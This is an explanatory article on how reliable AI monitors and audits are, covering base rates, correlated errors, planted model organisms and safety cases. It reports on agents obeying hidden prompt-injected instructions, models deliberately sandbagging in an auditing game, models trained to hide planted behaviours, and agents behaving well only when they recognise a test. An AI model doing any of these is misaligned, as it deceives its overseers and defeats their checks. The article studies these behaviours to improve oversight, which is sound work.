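Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily predict behaviour. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied agents that read emails and other text in which an attacker had hidden instructions. In 141 cases the agent, based on Qwen2.5 7B, took the unsafe action. In 99 it saw the attack but did not comply, and in 40 there was no attack. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish unsafe cases from all others, separated attacked cases from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But among the attacked cases, its scores before the action only weakly predicted whether the agent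 would comply (AUROC 0.672).

When Sinha retrained the probes on attacked cases only, the best one reached 0.853. A simple classifier given only the visible text reached 0.855, so the activations added nothing for this purpose. The first probe had learned to detect that the agent had read an attack, so an auditor who took its alarms to mean that the agent was about to obey would often have been wrong.

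### What an alarm and a silence are worth

The following figures are invented. One run in 10,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of faulty runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy ones. In a million runs, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty runs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 healthy runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 90, but those odds start so low that the run is still probably healthy.

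If there is no alarm, the chance of a fault falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here the fraction is 0.1 / 0.99, so silence cuts the odds of a fault about tenfold. The result still depends on how common faults are. If one run in ten were faulty, silence would leave about a 1 in 90 chance of a fault.

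The auditor also has to use the detection rate for the faults that matter. A monitor might catch 90% of crude faults but only 30% of the subtle ones that worry the auditor. For the subtle faults, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.99, so silence lowers the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 1.4, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 14,000.

Adding a second monitor with the same 90% detection rate can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on which faults it misses:

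| Second monitor | Faulty runs that both miss, out of 100 | Odds cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Misses faults independently of the first | 1 | About 98 |
| Catches half of what the first misses | 5 | About 20 |
| Misses the same faults as the first | 10 | About 10 |

Monitors built on language models are unlikely to be fully independent, even if different companies made the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting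 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Neither study tested monitors, and two monitors that use different evidence, such as activations and network logs, may have less in common. But the auditor should still measure how often the second monitor catches what the first one misses, rather than just multiply their miss rates. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an outside firm whose auditing agent belongs to the same model family as the audited agent. For most classes of fault, the firm would find and report only 8.9% of what the audited agent had missed. That figure comes from assumed values, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size in practice.

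### Measuring a detection rate

To estimate a detection rate, researchers need faults that they know are there. Natural faults are rare and often undiscovered, so researchers usually plant their own. A model with a planted fault is called a model organism. Concept injection similarly plants a known state in a model, but that state is temporary, unlike the lasting behaviour of a model organism.

Even a good result on such a test can leave the detection rate uncertain. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a language model that looked for planted flaws in programs that predict patients' outcomes. The model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but there were only 24 flawed programs, and the three runs on each always agreed. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was therefore 80% to 99%. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, a report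 of no flaw would cut the odds of a flaw about 5-fold at a detection rate of 80% and about 100-fold at 99%. The one flaw the model missed was the smallest of its type, which suggests that the detection rate would be lower for subtler flaws.

Finding a hidden behaviour in a language model is harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

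Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools without access to activations. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or could not distinguish from noise. A detection rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the reading. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

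False alarms need a separate test, because a monitor can rank cases well and still be useless at an acceptable alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe for agents that obey hidden instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Other monitors in the same test, set to allow 10% false alarms, produced nearly 20%. The test was slightly smaller than planned, and because it pooled ten attempts at each task, it doesn't predict the results for a single attempt.

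The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a run. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of ten independent checks will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of healthy runs. To certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 59 independent healthy cases. By the same formula, the 1% rate in the example above would need 299.

Testers also have to change the test conditions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a nearly perfect probe for malicious instructions shown to agents that operate a computer. The probe gave scrambled instructions almost the same scores as real ones, so it had probably learned to detect that something had been inserted. A probe trained on attacks delivered as text scored 0.512 on attacks visible on the screen, which is no better than chance.

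### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

In a blind auditing game, a red team plants faults and another team looks for them without knowing where they are. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the results of one such game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test, which may make it seem too weak to be dangerous. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. Unlike in earlier games, it could give the harmless models odd habits to mislead the investigators.

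The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 and could also train the models. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model unless it got a password | 25% | 96% |
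| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

To be right, the blue team had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a harmless model at most 50%. It got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates. Still, after the first phase it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for use. Yew was a padded copy of the model the team had received as a harmless reference, but the team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's failures suspicious.

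The probes did better than the team's other methods in the first phase. Researchers had trained them on activations from models told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. Double negatives also raised the probes' scores, which made Baobab look suspicious.

On Oak, one probe did not react even when the team instructed the model to sandbag, so the team ignored that probe's readings. Without that check, a normal reading might have reassured them about a model that was sandbagging. What counted as normal also depended on the comparison. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but not against a larger and more varied set.

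Training on one correct solution worked best. It greatly improved Cedar's scores, which exposed the sandbagging. Later analysis showed the training would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The training also improved some harmless models, including Baobab by 10 points on a science test, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model had been sandbagging.

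Taylor and colleagues do not derive a detection rate from the game. It had one blue team and only ten models, including those in a practice round. In the practice round, where the models were simpler and the harmless ones had no misleading habits, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no harmless model.

### When nobody can label the examples

The referee in that game knew which models were sandbagging, but even the people who build a test for deception may not know which of their examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) look for examples of strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence.

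Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests it isn't taking the owner's beliefs into account.

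Another difficulty is role-play. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. The benchmark counts the answer as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen even when they asked it to stop role-playing, so the claim may not have been a lie.

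These labels determine what a detection rate means. A detector that flags 90% of these examples may be detecting fiction, in which case one that flags none of them could be working perfectly. Researchers could instead use only cases in which the model writes down its intention to deceive. But then a detector that finds only written intentions would score as well as one that also finds unwritten ones, which auditors most need help finding. Cases from ordinary use aren't artificial, but the model's behavior in them has more possible explanations.

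Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test this. They recommend changing the situation in small ways to find out what a model's behaviour depends on, though this takes a long time for each example.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Planting a fault can leave traces that a natural fault would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they were finetuned from. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages, the differences revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the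 training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

The trace probably appeared because every training example was about the same subject. When the researchers mixed in ordinary text, most of it disappeared. So a fault that developed during months of varied training might leave no such trace, and the auditor may have no earlier copy of the model for comparison.

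That remedy is less reliable than it first seemed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give models the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Across eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify from activations in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

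Other changes had larger effects. With a tool that describes activations in words, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers built the quirk into a developer's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, the average was 10.8%. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

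The bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. One published model had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no explanation when an auditor asked why it had made a decision. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, a simple readout that turns activations into words revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still has the original's abilities and writing style, and blending its weights with the original's to limit the damage.

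The sandbagging game has the same uncertainty. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do it, which would leave clues. But it might also adapt to the investigation and be harder to catch. An auditor who wants a cautious estimate can plant the same fault in several ways and use the lowest detection rate, although a natural fault could still be harder to find.

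### What an internal reading adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) assigns internal evidence the role of explaining why a system behaves safely. Logs and other records from real use show whether it continues to do so.

Suppose the delivery firm has tested its robots in old streets lined with walls and now wants to use them in open squares. Its argument might have these parts:

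| Claim | Evidence | Without internal readings |
|---|---|---|
| A collision would do little harm | Tests of a speed limiter that works independently of the planner | Stands |
| The robots stayed on the pavement in the old streets | 5,000 trial runs, checked against street cameras | Stands |
| They did so by tracking the kerb | They changed course as predicted when engineers shifted its stored position | Fails |
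| They locate the kerb accurately in the squares | Comparison of the stored position with a separate rangefinder | Fails |
| They will therefore stay on the pavement in the squares | The two previous claims | Fails |

Without the internal readings, the firm would know only that its robots had behaved well near walls, which a wall-following routine could also explain. The firm could instead run trials in the squares, which might be simpler for ordinary traffic. Internal readings are more valuable for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage often. Even then, the firm still needs the speed limiter in case the argument is wrong.

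An argument that a language-model agent is safe is often weakest in assuming that the agent will behave in ordinary use as it did in tests. Suppose a company argues that its programming agent is safe because it behaved well in 2,000 tests, works without internet access, and leaves network logs that it can't alter. The agent might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagree about whether staged opportunities to misbehave provide meaningful evidence at all.

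Internal readings address this doubt. If researchers can suppress the agent's representation of being tested and it still behaves well, the tests are better evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Without such readings, the company could still conclude that the agent behaves well under test and that its isolation limits the harm it can do, but it would have much less reason to conclude that the agent would behave well if it were no longer isolated.

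The agent's written reasoning can support a similar argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that this argument relies on treating the absence of certain thoughts from the text as strong evidence that the system doesn't have them. That assumption is the second of the four claims, and it gets weaker when a model can do more without writing, as GPT-6 Astra can. The paper also warns that ruling out one dangerous action does not make a complete safety case.

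Limits on what a machine can do also compensate for missed alarms. Sinha found that the retrained probes could predict an unsafe action up to two steps in advance, but recommends using them only alongside isolation and restricted permissions. A warning two steps before an agent sends a confidential file would give the user time to intervene, but a rule that blocks sending files to unknown addresses would stop the agent even if the probe detected nothing.
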